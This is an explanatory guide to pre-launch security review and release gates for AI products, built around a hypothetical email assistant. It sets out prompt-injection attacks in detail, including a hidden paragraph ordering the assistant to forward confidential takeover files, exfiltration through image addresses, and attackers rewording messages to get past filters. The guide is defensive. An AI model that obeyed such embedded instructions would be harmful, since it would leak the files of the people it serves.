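# Security review before AI products launch: release gates, pressure to ship early, and the right of staff to refuse

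## What a release gate is and why AI products need one

A release gate is a point in a product's development that the product may not pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body approves it. The most important gate for an AI product comes just before launch, when someone has to decide whether the product is secure enough to use, often with the launch date already fixed. Ordinary companies face this decision when they build or buy an AI tool, and so do frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models.

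Gates are older than AI products and began as a way to manage investment rather than security. Robert Cooper developed a widely used version, Stage-Gate, in the 1980s, according to KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a guide from a British innovation network. The method divides the work from idea to launch into stages, and between stages managers decide whether to keep funding the project. Systems engineers use a similar gate, which SEBoK's *Decision Gate (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for the profession, defines as an approval event with entry and exit criteria, after which work continues only if the decision-makers agree. Route Fifty's *How control gates can help secure the software development life cycle* (2009) recommended gates for software security, partly because an executive who has approved a project at a gate cannot plausibly deny knowing that its security controls were missing.

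### The four parts of a gate

A hypothetical email assistant for office workers reads incoming mail, searches the company's documents and sends messages on their behalf. Its release gate needs evidence, criteria, a person who decides and a set of possible outcomes.

The evidence is what the team brings to the gate, which here might be a report on 500 test emails in which testers hid orders to send company documents to an outside address. A release criterion is a condition, written before testing, that the product must meet. KTN gives the commercial example of a projected market growth rate of 6% or better. For the assistant, the criterion could be that none of the 500 emails causes it to send a document outside the company. Writing the criterion first matters because otherwise, if three emails succeed, the meeting becomes a negotiation over whether three is too many, among people who all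 know the launch date.

Stage-Gate, the firm that promotes Cooper's method, assigns gate decisions to a cross-functional team of business leaders. They judge each project on strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's core competencies, and financial reward against risk. These criteria don't include security, so a company that runs its AI product through an existing gate of this kind has to add a security criterion and someone competent to judge whether the product meets it.

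The gate ends in a go/no-go decision, which can be to proceed, proceed with conditions, or stop. Launching the assistant with its sending function switched off would be proceeding with conditions. Stage-Gate divides the negative decisions into killing a project, holding it, and sending it back for more work.

According to IF4IT's *How SDLC Readiness Gates Should Make Progression Decisions*, a chapter in a guide to software development practice, a product passes a gate only when the authorised person has recorded a justified decision. Attending a meeting, submitting a checklist or reaching the scheduled date does not count as passing. Many companies hold a meeting before launch, but it is not a gate unless it leads to such a decision.

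### The life of an AI product

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, sorts its requirements into five phases, from design to end of life. Using seven stages instead makes the assistant's history easier to follow.

| Stage | What happens to the email assistant | ETSI phase |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The team decides which mailboxes and documents the assistant may reach, and whether it may send mail without asking | Secure design |
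| Data and model selection | The team picks a supplier's language model and the documents the assistant will search | Secure development |
| Building | Engineers write the model's standing instructions and connect it to mail and document search | Secure development |
| Testing | Testers try ordinary use, then attack the assistant | Secure development |
| Release | The company switches the assistant on, perhaps for a small group first | Secure deployment |
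| Operation | Staff monitor the assistant's behaviour, fix faults and install updates | Secure maintenance |
| Retirement | The company withdraws the assistant's access and disposes of its data and models | Secure end of life |

A company can put a gate between any two of these stages, and the security work differs at each. Stopping a product at an early gate wastes less money, because in Stage-Gate's scheme every stage costs more than the one before it. A refusal at design may waste a few weeks of planning, while a refusal after testing puts the whole build in doubt. Companies still need to make decisions after launch, since ETSI also has requirements for updates, monitoring and disposal.

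### Security and safety

Security is protection against attackers and against misuse of access, while safety concerns harm from the system's own behaviour. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes that Chinese engineers use separate words for two ideas that *anquan* can cover, distinguishes them by the direction of harm. In a safety failure the system harms its environment, and in a security failure the environment harms the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them by intent, treating accidental harm as a safety matter and deliberate harm as a security matter. The two tests usually agree, but they give different answers when a worker uses an AI assistant to send threatening mail. The first test would call this a safety failure because the system harms someone outside it, and the second would call it a security failure because the harm is deliberate. Under the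 definition above, it is a security failure because the worker is misusing access.

Safety failures and security breaches are fairly distinct in a program that only drafts text, but they can overlap in the email assistant because it also acts. If the assistant attaches the wrong client's contract to a reply, with no attacker involved, that is a safety failure. But suppose a stranger's email contains hidden instructions and the assistant sends the stranger the same contract. The attack came from outside, as in a security breach, but the assistant did the harm, using access that the company had deliberately given it.

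*Not All Anquan Is the Same* makes the general point that a security event can become a safety accident. A safety mechanism can also give attackers something new to attack. For example, if the assistant locked any mailbox that seemed to be accidentally leaking files, an attacker could trigger the lock to shut out the finance director.

Because of this overlap, an email assistant can pass the release gate without anyone testing how it handles an email containing instructions for it. One team may test the assistant on ordinary mail while another checks its logins and servers, and both can report a pass.

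### What ordinary software checks miss

An engineer can learn what a conventional mail filter does with a message by reading the rule in its code. The email assistant has no such rule because at its centre is a large language model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of text. That training produces a mass of numbers that nobody can read as a list of instructions. According to SecurityBrief UK, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says these systems remain vulnerable because they rely on patterns in training data rather than on strict enforcement of rules.

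Developers do not always build this way. Shadow AI Watch, in a second-hand summary of findings by the security firm CyberCX, lists applications that check a user's authorisation inside the model's context, the text the model is working from. In the assistant, this check would be a sentence in its standing instructions restricting salary files to personnel staff. The model may follow that sentence nearly every time, but nothing outside the model enforces it. Because the sentence shows only what the developers intended, a reviewer has to test the assistant to find out what it does, and a test covers only a sample of the emails that could arrive.

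Email also brings in text from strangers, and the assistant may obey it. Prompt injection is an attack that gets an AI system to treat text it reads as an instruction. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives an example very close to the invented product, in which an AI assistant that handles email receives a message that addresses it directly and tells it to forward something. The post groups prompt injection with older attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data, and the database runs them.

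In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, says he thinks the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing data to a database in a form that it will never treat as a command. A language model has no equivalent boundary between data and commands. It receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

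If that is right, it limits what a release criterion can require. A gate for a conventional website can require engineers to close the SQL hole, but the assistant will still carry some residual risk after all planned protections are in place, and somebody has to decide before launch how much is acceptable. The size of the possible damage then matters as much as the odds of an attack working. David C sets the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, which for the assistant means searching company documents and sending mail in an employee's name. The history of SQL injection is an argument for making this decision before launch. By David C's account, these attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had dealt with the problem.

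The third difficulty is that the product can change even when nobody at the company has changed it. The assistant's maker may well rent its model from a supplier, perhaps a frontier developer, and run it on the supplier's computers. When the supplier updates that model, the assistant may treat the same email differently, even though its own code hasn't changed. If the assistant passed the gate in March, that result is evidence about the model the supplier was running then, and it may not hold after an update.

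Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary of the ETSI standard, calls for companies to treat a major update as a significant change to the system and reassess its security. Part of this reassessment can be automated. Adrian Sanabria, in IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), recommends automating red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system as an adversary would, and running it on every deployment, as developers already do with code tests. But a supplier's update may not involve any deployment by the customer, so the customer would also need notice of the change or tests that run on a schedule.

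### How many organisations check before they deploy

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 40% whose organisations review tools periodically and 24% whose organisations review them only once, and a single review will not catch a later model update. Another 29% said their organisation had no process and 7% did not know. The report's year-on-year chart counts both groups as "no".

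The 2026 figures come from 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, who answered between late August and 1 October 2025. They included 316 chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives in charge of security) and 105 chief executives. The previous year's edition, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), had 321 respondents. A rise of 27 points is too large to explain by chance in samples of that size. But the Forum doesn't describe random selection in either year, and a change in who answered could account for some of the rise.

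A firm that reports having a process may also still lack a release gate. The question covers only assessment, which supplies the evidence for a gate. It doesn't cover the criteria for release, who decides, or whether they can stop the launch. A firm could truthfully answer yes if it sent its supplier a questionnaire, filed the answers and launched on the planned day.

Among 113 CISOs surveyed by IANS, a research and advisory firm for security executives, and its partner Artico Search, about 71% said their organisations had not yet conducted adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% said such testing was not currently a priority. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* describes the same 71% as organisations that "haven't tested their AI systems at all", which is a much stronger claim. The narrower wording is more reliable, because a company could test its assistant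 for accuracy and check its permissions without ever attacking it.

The date of the figure is less certain. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, dates the survey of 113 CISOs to April and May 2026 but attributes the testing result to an earlier study by the same two firms. IANS presents the result as part of the 113-person data. Even a random sample of 113 would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t* reports a similar figure from a vendor's survey. SandboxAQ questioned 102 senior security leaders in the US and EU and found that 28% of organisations had carried out a full AI security assessment.

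The Forum's 64% and the 29% of organisations in IANS's data that have done adversarial testing come from different questions put to different people. Both figures can be roughly right if many pre-deployment assessments don't include an attack. At such a company, the email assistant would reach its release gate with a completed assessment before anyone had sent it a hostile email.

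## Security work at each stage of development

Security work begins at design, long before the release gate. At that stage, the email assistant's makers decide what it may read and where it may send information, and those decisions mostly determine whether it can leak a company's files.

### Design

Developers first need to decide whether the job needs AI at all. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in 2023, requires developers to be confident that AI is the most appropriate way to do the task. ETSI requires a company that is deciding whether to create an AI system to document the business need, the security risks and its plans for dealing with them. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teams should question a project before anyone builds anything,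 and that the people commissioning a system should specify what it must never do. For the assistant, the rule might be that it never sends a company document outside the company unless an employee has chosen both the document and the recipient. That rule is specific enough for testers to try to break it later.

One of the two documents this stage produces is a permission list, which names the mailboxes and folders the assistant may open and the actions it may take. ETSI allows only the permissions that a system needs to function, and requires a risk assessment of them. When an assistant's selling point is that it can find anything, people can disagree about which permissions it needs, so the team should expect to debate access to each folder.

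The other document is a threat model, which describes what an attacker could want from the system, how they could get it, and what defenses they would face. The project should stop at this stage if nobody can describe a version of the assistant that is worth selling and follows the rule about documents.

### A threat model for one attack

Suppose an attacker wants the draft terms of a takeover and has nothing to work with except an employee's email address. The attacker sends that employee an ordinary-looking message. One paragraph, in white text on a white background, instructs any AI assistant reading it to find documents about the takeover and forward them to an outside address. The theft succeeds only if five things happen in order:

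1. The message reaches the mailbox and the assistant reads it, perhaps because the employee has asked for a summary of the morning's mail.
2. The model treats the hidden paragraph as an instruction.
3. The assistant searches the company's documents, using the employee's access, and opens the takeover files.
4. The assistant writes a message to the attacker and attaches or quotes the files.
5. The message leaves before anyone stops it.

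Blocking any one of these steps stops the attack. The company can do little about the first, because the assistant's job includes reading mail from strangers. Developers can work on the second by training the model to ignore such paragraphs or by filtering them out, but they can't be sure that either will work. Even if the model obeys only 1% of hostile messages, an attacker can send 500 differently worded ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Real attempts are not independent, since similar messages tend to fail together, but an attacker can also buy the same assistant and practise on it.

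The last three steps run through ordinary software, such as the document search and the mail server, where a programmer can write a rule that holds whatever the model produces. Whether a protection removes the danger or only makes it less likely depends mostly on whether it is a rule of this kind or relies on the judgement of a person or a model.

| Design choice | Effect on this attack | What remains, or what the company gives up |
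|---|---|---|
| The assistant can write drafts but has no sending function | Removes automatic forwarding | An employee may send a bad draft unread |
| The mail server refuses the assistant's messages to outside addresses | Removes direct forwarding to the attacker | The assistant cannot answer customers, and an internal mailing list may include outsiders |
| Software switches off document search in any session that has read outside mail | Removes access to the document store | Confidential material in the mailbox itself is still exposed |
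| The assistant has no access to the takeover folder | Removes those files from reach | Copies elsewhere, and every other file, remain exposed |
| An employee approves each outgoing message | Makes success less likely | Busy people approve without reading |
| A filter scans incoming mail for hidden instructions | Makes success less likely | New wording may get through |
| The standing instructions forbid obeying orders found in mail | Makes success less likely | The model may not follow them |
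| Staff receive an alert after unusual sending | Limits the damage | The first files have already gone |

In this table, "removes" applies to only one route. Even an assistant with no sending function could leak a file if the employee's mail program loads pictures from the web automatically. The hidden paragraph could get the assistant to put a picture in its summary, with text from the takeover documents in the picture's web address. When the mail program fetched the picture, the attacker's server would receive that text. The team therefore has to list every way information can leave, including calendar invitations and shared links, and decide how to handle each.

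Approval by an employee is the hardest protection to classify. ETSI requires developers who rely on human oversight to build and verify technical measures that support it. For the assistant, this could mean a confirmation screen where ordinary software, rather than the model, shows the true recipient and the names of the attached files. A careful employee using that screen would stop the attack nearly every time, but someone who approves forty messages in a morning might not. Designers should therefore count approval as reducing the chance that the attack succeeds.

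De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, propose putting the fixed rules in one place. Their tool helps security analysts search a company's security records. An AI model drafts each search, and a separate program, called a broker, checks it against rules on permissions, data sources, time range and volume before it runs. They also want the model to treat text in the records as evidence rather than as instructions, because an attacker may have written some of it.

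The assistant could use a broker in the same way. The model would propose sending a certain file to a certain address, and the broker would allow or refuse it. The benefit depends on the broker's rules. A ban on attachments to outside addresses removes one way for files to leak, while a rule to block anything a second model judges suspicious again only makes a leak less likely.

A defensible design might let the assistant send messages to named colleagues by itself but only draft messages to outsiders. It would have no document search while handling outside mail, employees would add attachments by hand, and the takeover and personnel folders would be off limits. Some risk would remain, because an employee might send an unread draft that quotes a confidential email, or an attacker might already control a colleague's mailbox. The threat model should record both risks and who accepts them. This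 product is less impressive than one that answers customers from the company's files unaided, and it is better to argue about that before the company has promised anyone the fuller version.

### Data, models and components

The next check is on provenance, meaning where each part of the product came from and who could have altered it. The assistant's makers rent a model, so they have to examine the supplier. NCSC and CISA advise checking a supplier's security before relying on its model, and controlling what data goes to an outside service. The makers would need to know, for example, whether the supplier keeps the emails it processes or trains new models on them.

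When a company downloads a model to run on its own machines, the model's files can contain code that runs when someone opens them. NCSC and CISA therefore advise treating such files as untrusted software and opening them in isolation. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for model components they share. A hash is a short string computed from a file. A recipient who computes a different string knows that the file has changed, but a matching string doesn't show that the original file was safe.

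Poisoned training data is harder to detect. An attacker may influence a model by planting false or malicious text on public websites, if the model's developer later collects it. ETSI notes that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all, and therefore requires them to record how they obtained public data. A developer who also records the web address and date of collection, as ETSI recommends, can at least check whether a site known to be poisoned was in the training set. For a rented model, the makers of the email assistant can only ask the supplier whether such records exist.

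ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk of functions that a model has but the product doesn't need. Suppose the assistant's rented model can read pictures as well as text, but the assistant only needs text. If the makers leave picture reading on, an attacker can put the hidden paragraph in an image, where a filter that scans text won't detect it. The simplest way to manage the risk is to switch off the unused functions.

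This stage produces an inventory of models, data sources and software libraries, with their versions and suppliers. ETSI's rules also require a developer or operator who intends to use an already released model to rerun evaluations on it instead of relying on the supplier's results. If a component's origin is unknown, the project should stop until someone replaces or justifies the component. ETSI accepts a written justification for a poorly documented component, for instance that no other supplier offers one, but then requires a risk assessment and protections to compensate.

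### Building

While a product is being built, automated checks can do much of the review and block a change without a meeting. De La Cruz and colleagues list conditions that should block a change to their tool. Some are familiar from other software, such as a password left in the code or a serious flaw in an outside library. Others protect the limits set during design by blocking changes that give the model access to more data or disable an approval rule. If an engineer tried to fix a customer's complaint by giving the assistant access to the takeover folder, the checks would block the change.

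These checks have to cover the model's standing instructions as well as the code. Editing one sentence can change how the assistant handles mail, and a code scanner would not flag it. ETSI recommends logging changes to these instructions. It also requires a separate development environment with restricted access, which in practice should keep engineers from testing unfinished versions on real mailboxes.

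AI coding agents may write some of the code, which increases the load on reviewers. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of others' findings, describes a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous coding agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the gap to later stages such as review and testing, which have not sped up as much. The paper also mentions a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding sessions in which agent-written code had more security vulnerabilities than human-written code.

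GitHub, which hosts code for many companies, now scans changes from coding agents for vulnerabilities, risky libraries and exposed passwords before the agent finishes its submission. According to Bhati, GitHub credits an equivalent check on its own agent with preventing hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since 2025. This is GitHub's own count, and it doesn't show how many of these problems would have reached users.

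By the end of this stage, the team should have a record of every check and an audit trail of changes to code, settings and instructions. De La Cruz and colleagues would also not let the team package a release that lacked instructions for undoing it.

### Attack testing before release

Testers now try to carry out the attack in the threat model. They send the hidden paragraph in many wordings and hide it in attachments, quoted replies and calendar invitations. These trials mostly test the second step, whether the model follows the hidden instructions. The rules in the broker and the mail server need a separate test, in which testers assume the model has already followed them. Testers bypass the model and use the assistant's tools directly to try to send the takeover file to an outside address. If the message goes out, the rules don't block the attack, even if the model ignored the hidden instructions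 in every earlier trial.

Many AI red teams would skip this second test, if Majumdar and colleagues are right that red teams now concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the systems around them. The assistant's most serious fault could be a mailing list with an outside member, and testers would not find it by questioning the model.

ETSI requires the developer to test what it releases, and the organisation that deploys the system to test it again with the developer's support. The second test can find problems the first cannot, because the developer does not have the organisation's folders, mailing lists and mail rules. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills but does not require them.

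Testing produces a report that identifies the exact model version, instructions and permissions tested. If an attack gets the product to forward a confidential file, the release should stop, though setting pass marks for attacks that succeed only occasionally is harder. The release should also stop if the report lacks a version number, because nobody could then tell which product had passed.

### Launch

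At launch, the company needs to be able to detect an attack, stop it and work out what happened. ETSI requires organisations that run AI systems to log what the system and its users do. The assistant's log has to link each outgoing message to the email the assistant was reading when it wrote the message, the files it had open and the person who approved the message. Investigators could then tell whether the model had proposed sending the takeover file and the broker had wrongly allowed it, or whether an employee had sent the file by hand. The log will contain confidential text, and NCSC and CISA advise protecting logs as sensitive data.

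Rollback, the return to an earlier working version, is less useful here than in most software because it can stop the assistant from forwarding more files but cannot retrieve those already sent. In the first ten minutes, a switch that turns off sending for every user is more useful than fully restoring last month's version. ETSI requires developers and operators to write and test an incident plan and a recovery plan. The assistant's incident plan might cover who can use the switch at night, how to find every mailbox that received the same hostile message, and who tells the owners of the leaked files.

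The company should also tell users what it couldn't fix. Under ETSI's standard, developers who find a threat they cannot resolve must inform the organisations that run the system, which must then inform their users. If David C of the NCSC is right that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, every maker of an email assistant should give such a notice. A launch should not go ahead without working logs, a tested off switch and someone on duty who is authorised to use it.

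### Changes after launch, and retirement

After launch, the main difficulty is knowing when the earlier approval no longer applies. NCSC and CISA suggest treating major updates like new versions, and ETSI recommends the same. ETSI does require developers and operators to repeat their threat modelling and risk management for any security risk that a new or changed setting creates.

For the email assistant, these changes should reopen the review:

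- The supplier replaces or updates the model.
- Someone edits the standing instructions.
- The assistant gains a new tool, such as a calendar, or access to another document store.
- The company removes an approval step or extends the assistant to staff with more sensitive mail.
- An incident or a newly published attack contradicts the threat model.

A review after each change needn't repeat every check. After adding a calendar tool, the team needs to recheck how information can leave the system, and after switching to a new model, it needs to rerun the tests with hostile emails. Suppliers can make these reviews easier by offering early access to a new model and keeping the old version available, as both guides suggest.

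Retirement gets less attention than launch, but an abandoned assistant may still hold a valid login to every mailbox it served. The company has to withdraw that access first. ETSI then requires it to involve whoever controls the data and to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Majumdar and colleagues note that copies may remain in backups and that other systems may depend on the retired one. For example, a sales team might rely on the assistant to pass on urgent complaints, even though nobody has written this down. Majumdar and colleagues also note that secure deletion can conflict with record-keeping laws and can remove old failure reports that would help whoever builds the successor. The company should record what it deleted, what it kept and why, and should treat the retirement as unfinished until somebody has confirmed that the old login no longer works.

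### What the main guides require

The guides behind much of this work are partly based on one another. The ETSI standard has the same five phases as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* because it was developed from that code. Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*, a law firm's note, dates the code to 31 January 2025 and describes it as voluntary. The UK government added a principle on end of life after a public consultation, then took the code to ETSI. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and the European standard in December 2025, and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw anything that conflicts with it.

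The UK's technology department, DSIT, promised in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to revise the code to mirror ETSI's text. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British trade association techUK, still described that revision as coming soon. A company starting now should therefore work from the ETSI standard. The 2023 guidelines are older, but in NCSC's *Introducing guidelines for secure AI system development*, both agencies commit to reviewing them regularly.

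| Stage | NCSC and CISA | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Model the threats and restrict the actions an AI component can trigger | Required: a written assessment before deciding to build, threat analysis and minimal permissions |
| Data and model selection | Hold suppliers to the standards that apply to other software | Required: risk assessment of outside components and fresh evaluations of released models |
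| Building | Document data, models and instructions, and keep track of shortcuts in the engineering | Required: separate development environments and an audit trail |
| Testing | Release only after security evaluation, such as red teaming | Required: tests by both developer and operator. Recommended: independent testers |
| Release | Prepare incident plans and make the secure setting the default | Required: tested incident and recovery plans, and guidance for users |
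| Operation | Monitor inputs and behaviour, and treat major updates like new versions | Required: logging. Recommended: log analysis and new tests after major updates |
| Retirement | No separate stage, but plans should cover decommissioning | Required: secure deletion |

The two guides set out mostly the same work but differ more on who has to do it. NCSC and CISA write mainly for the provider of a system, and want providers to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain. ETSI divides the duties among developers, the operators who deploy a system, and the data custodians who control permission to use the data. A firm that buys the email assistant can therefore find its duties more easily in ETSI's standard than in the 2023 guidelines.

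NIST, the US standards institute, organises its advice differently. Its profile for generative AI, published in July 2024 as Special Publication 800-218A, adds AI-specific tasks to a general framework for secure software development. The tasks fall under four headings: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. The profile covers building models and putting them into other software, but not deploying or operating AI systems. The assistant's makers could use it for training data and code, but would need another guide for incident plans and off switches.

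Neither the guidance from NCSC and CISA nor the guidance from ETSI sets a pass mark for the security tests or specifies who can block a launch, so neither amounts to a release gate.

### A fully specified sequence of gates

De La Cruz and colleagues describe release gates for their security-search tool. An Engineering Review Board examines the evidence three times, and each approval allows the tool more real-world exposure. The table adds what each gate could mean for the email assistant.

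| Gate | What approval permits | Evidence the board needs | Equivalent for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offline trial | System design, limits on data, inputs to the threat model and a package that lets others repeat the tests | Invented mailboxes and a mail server with no outside connection |
| 1 | Shadow pilot on limited real data, with no automated response | Read-only access, approved data sources, broker rules, staff training, monitoring and success criteria for the pilot | Volunteers' real mail, with the assistant recording what it would have sent |
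| 2 | Controlled production | Pilot results, cost and speed reports, complete audit records, named responsibilities, a process for changes and acceptance of residual risk | Live use by a limited group |

The design also has stop conditions. The board halts the project if it finds excessive access rights, missing audit logs, exposed passwords, unstable costs, unresolved privacy concerns, an inability to roll back, or any power to change live systems. Some of these are open to argument, since a team under pressure can claim that its access rights are not excessive. The targets for the offline tests are more exact. At least 95% of the searches the AI writes must fit the structure of the database, and every search must have a time limit where the rules require one. The broker must also block every unsafe request that testers have planted, though this target doesn't cover requests the testers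 didn't think of.

The paper proposes a design and reports no results from working security teams. It presents the design as ready for review and controlled trials, and says that stronger claims would need replays of past incidents, simulated attacks and pilots with real analysts.

It also doesn't fully fit the assistant. The paper's chosen tool only reads data, and the paper says that actions such as deleting emails or disabling accounts need separate governance. An assistant that sends mail has the kind of power that the paper's stop conditions forbid. During the shadow pilot the assistant would send nothing, so the pilot could show what it would have sent but not whether the mail server's rules held against a real attempt. The assistant's makers would need another gate before they switched sending on, and the evidence at that gate would need to include the direct test of those rules.

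Validated deployment, a newer principle for AI agents, supports the same conclusion. It bases the criteria for release on how independently an agent acts, how sensitive its setting is and what it can do, and it also covers updates and withdrawal. Under this principle, a version of the assistant that only writes drafts could launch on less evidence than one that also sends them. Each added capability would need its own approval, even if the model and most of the code stayed the same.

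### Microsoft's halt in 2002

The best-known security process that a large company has run for years is Microsoft's. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through flaws in its server software. In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all staff that they should choose security when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues. The following month the Windows division stopped work on new features. About 8,500 people took security training and then spent roughly two months reviewing code, writing threat models and testing for weaknesses.

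A halt on that scale is expensive, and engineers find problems only after they have built them in. Microsoft later spread the same work across ordinary development through its Security Development Lifecycle, which it made mandatory for most of its products in 2004. Teams write threat models during design, run code-scanning tools while building, and go through a final security review before release. A 2019 supplement adapts the threat models to machine learning, and its advice includes assuming that an attacker has compromised both the training data and whoever supplied it.

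By Microsoft's own figures, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities fell after the change. Researchers and the company disclosed 119 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in the year after its 2001 release. They disclosed 66, about 45% fewer, in the first year of Windows Vista, the first desktop version to go through the whole lifecycle.

These counts cannot show that the lifecycle caused the fall, because Microsoft changed much else in Windows in the five years between the two releases. A count of disclosed vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look. Thousands of engineers searched Windows for flaws during the 2002 halt, which fell within XP's first year, and some of what they found may have added to XP's total. But outside researchers had better tools by 2007 and may have found a larger share of Vista's flaws, which would bias the comparison the other way. A stronger test would compare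 similar products from the same years, some built under the lifecycle and some without it, but Microsoft had few products of the second kind once it made the process mandatory.

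## What evidence shows that a product is ready

The main guides set no pass marks, so a company has to write its own release criteria before testing starts. The makers of the email assistant have to decide which flaws block the launch, how often an attack may succeed, and how much of the threat model the tests must cover. They also need proof that staff can notice an attack and stop it.

### From test results to a pass or a fail

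Testers often find more flaws than a company can fix before launch. Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations need not address every risk a red team finds, but they want each finding tracked and ranked, and the fixes checked for new problems. A company can use that ranking to set a severity threshold for release. The assistant's makers might call a flaw critical if an outsider can use it to get a company document without an employee's help. A flaw would be serious if the attack also needs an employee's mistake, such as approving a message unread, and minor if it leaks nothing confidential. The makers could then require that no critical flaws remain open at launch and that another protection demonstrably covers any serious ones.

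These definitions depend on what the attacker gets, which testers can check. If they depended on a word such as "unlikely", the team could argue in the week before launch that a critical flaw was only a serious one.

Coverage is the share of the threat model that the tests have exercised. If testers send 500 hostile emails but no hostile calendar invitations, they have no evidence about how the product handles invitations. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing of AI systems is limited to English and that most AI experts overlook threats from insiders. A company with an office in Warsaw would need to test instructions hidden in Polish as well, and attacks sent from a colleague's mailbox. The researchers also report that AI specialists have not agreed on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming. A decision-maker who hears that an assistant passed red teaming therefore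 learns very little without knowing what the testers tried.

Even thorough tests cover only the dangers that somebody has imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This is a good argument for releasing a product in stages. A small or vetted group uses it first, which can reveal failures the tests missed, and the company widens access only as evidence comes in.

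Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes binding all the evidence into one signed release manifest. It would hold the test results, unresolved findings, thresholds, access controls, arrangements for monitoring and rollback, the approval and an expiry date. An expiry date suits the assistant well, because its supplier may change the model underneath it. The criteria in such a manifest might look like this:

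| What the gate checks | Possible criterion for the email assistant | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | No open flaw that gives an outsider a document without an employee's help | A plan to fix one after launch |
| Attack success rate | No successes in 3,000 varied hostile emails | A statement that testers "couldn't break it" |
| Coverage | At least one test of every route by which information can leave | Thousands of tests of one route |
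| Fixed rules | The mail server refuses every forbidden message that testers send with the assistant's own tools | The model declined to send the message |
| Monitoring | A staged attack reaches the person on duty within 15 minutes | An alert that nobody has ever triggered |
| Off switch | Sending stops for every user within a minute, in the live system | A written procedure |

### What a clean test proves

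An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their aim. Suppose testers send the assistant 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. The true rate, p, may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. After 300 failed attempts, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but they can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero.

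With 500 emails, the bound rises from about 0.6% after no successes to just under 1% after one and about 1.5% after three. A team that finds three successes, fixes the flaws behind them and reruns the same 500 emails will probably find none. To claim a bound of 0.6%, it needs to test with new emails, because it has changed the product to suit the old ones.

The threat model included attackers who can retry. If each of k independent attempts has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 63% when p = 1% and k = 100.

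| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries, if the rate is at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers need about 5,840 attempts that all fail, or 58 for every try the attacker gets. Sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker may have 10,000 tries. The same assurance would then take more than half a million tests.

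All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, because testers usually write a few attacks and generate variations on them. Suppose the 300 emails are 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and variations on the same idea tend to fail together. The team then has closer to ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%.

The attacker's odds also change when attempts are not independent. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do. An attacker who sends a single wording a hundred times has a 1% chance of success, well below the 63% given by the formula. But an attacker who tries all hundred wordings is certain to succeed, and can then use the successful email against every company that has bought the assistant. Testers should therefore report results for each wording,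 and send each one several times because a model may respond differently to the same email.

The larger difficulty is that attackers adapt. A fixed test set samples only the attacks its writers knew about, and the 3/n bound applies only to attacks like those. An attacker can see which messages fail, change them and concentrate on the weakest route. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks this way, and he warns against filters that block known phrases because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

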